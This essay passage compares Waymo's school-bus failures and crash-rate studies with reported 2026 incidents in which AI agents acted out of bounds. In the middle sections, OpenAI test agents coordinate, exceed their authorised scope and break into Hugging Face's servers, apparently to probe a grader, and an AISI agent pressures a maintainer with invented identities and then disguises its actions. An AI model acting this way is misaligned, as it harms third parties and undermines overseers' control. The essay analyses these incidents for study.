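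For the remaining incidents, the public records describe what the cars did but rarely what they detected. NHTSA says the Atlanta car failed to remain stopped, which suggests that the software detected the bus and then treated it as something the car could pass. Other cars may not have stopped at all. The evidence does not show whether the software failed to recognise the signals, failed to connect them with the duty to wait, or gave more weight to some other consideration.

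Waymo's attempts at correction are more informative. The company could change thousands of cars at once, and its engineers knew exactly which rule the cars were breaking. Even so, the latest incident in the Safety Board's account came almost four months after the one in Atlanta. The car on 12 January stopped without help, so it evidently already had some version of the rule. It had difficulty applying the rule, as Briggs's robot did among the soda cans.

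### Crash rates

A few bad cases are weak evidence of how safely these cars drive overall. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA up to January 2025 and used police records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

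Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death over 56.7 million miles, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The researchers work for Waymo, although the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths alone. The American average is about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have about 0.7 deaths over the same distance.

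These results count against the idea that a machine must keep learning from its own experience to act competently in open surroundings. Waymo's engineers learn from the fleet's driving and release new software, but the cars do not learn on their own between releases. Because every car has a body, the results don't show whether a body is necessary.

Crash rates also leave out most of what happened in Austin. The car that passed the bus on 12 January hit nobody, so the incident would not appear in a study of this kind. A car could pass every school bus it encountered and have no crashes on its record until a child stepped into the road.

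### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model with its own task, was told to attack a piece of software using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep most of the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained access to its servers and some private data.

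OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. It also gave access to outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

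This reasoning gives much more direct evidence than the vehicle records of whether a system failed to see something or disregarded it. Wijk and colleagues examined 10 to 30 of the agents' records for signs that the agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that they did, and none concluded that the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that its user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

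Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, but a few agents refused to take part. One agent asked the others whether it could email a real person to request access to data, and another vetoed the idea as manipulative. The first agent obeyed, although it was using a system the group had broken into.

On this evidence, most of the agents whose reasoning the investigators examined recognised that the attack was out of bounds but disregarded this, as the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect. This was not a frame-problem failure, because the agents recognised a relevant consideration despite having no bodies. Cruise's taxi, by contrast, did not recognise the woman beneath it as a reason not to move.

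The agents were better at judging whether the attack was ethical than whether it would help them. They already had a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but they believed a grader would read their records and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grading worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents feared, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

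Two other findings are harder to classify. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records and found only three to six agents, fewer than one in 200, that considered alerting a human or otherwise reporting what was happening, and none that did so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, or saw no easy way to do it. The rest may never have considered the option, which would be a failure of relevance, like a hospital robot that never considers calling a nurse. Some may also have dismissed the idea without writing it down.

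In the second finding, an agent hesitated because it recognised that it was about to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then sent it the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says that the first agent forgot its qualms and treated the message as authorisation. The published extracts do not show whether it weighed its doubts against the supposed permission and found them weaker, or whether the message changed what it was attending to, so that the doubts dropped out of its reasoning altogether. The second possibility would be a version of Wheeler's inter-context problem, in which a consideration present in one context is lost in the next.

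There are also general reasons to be cautious about the agents' written reasoning. Most records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to search them. These search agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the search agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. An agent may also write down a doubt that doesn't affect what it does.

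OpenAI had left out several safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure what the models could do. In later tests, it found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The reason is unclear. The added instructions might lead a model to include a consideration it would otherwise leave out, or to give more weight to one it already included.

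People also failed to see what mattered, because an important fact did not reach those who needed it. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know the board existed or why it mattered. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.

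### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The second set of agent incidents came to light later the same month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

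Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages should not be treated as stable rates, because most of the actions were part of one continuous effort by a single agent. That agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

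When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This could mean that it knew people would object, and so saw the relevant consideration and disregarded it. But the agent was working on a challenge set in a simulated network, so it may have thought it was deceiving characters in a game. AISI says its evidence is mixed on when the agent understood that its actions were real. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which more carefully describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people".

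If the agent believed the people were fictional, it missed the most important moral fact about its situation. Its deception would then be closer to a frame-problem failure than the attack on Hugging Face was, especially if it never considered whether anyone real was involved. If it knew they were real, it disregarded them. Researchers might be able to tell which by examining the model's internal states, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, to see whether a representation of real people was active when the agent chose its actions. AISI has not reported such a test.

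The institute had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, and says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. The designers faced a version of the logician's old difficulty with frame axioms, since nobody can list every harmful thing an agent should not do. But a longer list might not have been enough. OpenAI's agents were explicitly told to use only the intended flaw, and they put great effort into getting around that instruction.

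Impossible tasks played a part in both incidents. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going out of bounds, but agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. Both organisations have responded with closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which would give agents a reason to act on the doubts they already have.

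### Missing totals

None of these records shows how often such failures happen. The Austin school district reported the buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally, but nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars waited for. If the cars met 10,000 stopped buses during the period in which the district first counted 19 incidents, they failed 0.19% of the time, which might be better than human drivers manage. If they met only 200, they failed 9.5% of the time, which would be alarming.

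The totals for software agents are even less certain. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. Until they do, a rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are behaving worse or that more people are checking. The agents in the two July incidents were working under conditions ordinary users do not encounter, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

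An incident also has to leave evidence before anyone can investigate it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its network. A hospital robot that disturbed a grieving family might leave no evidence unless the family complained.
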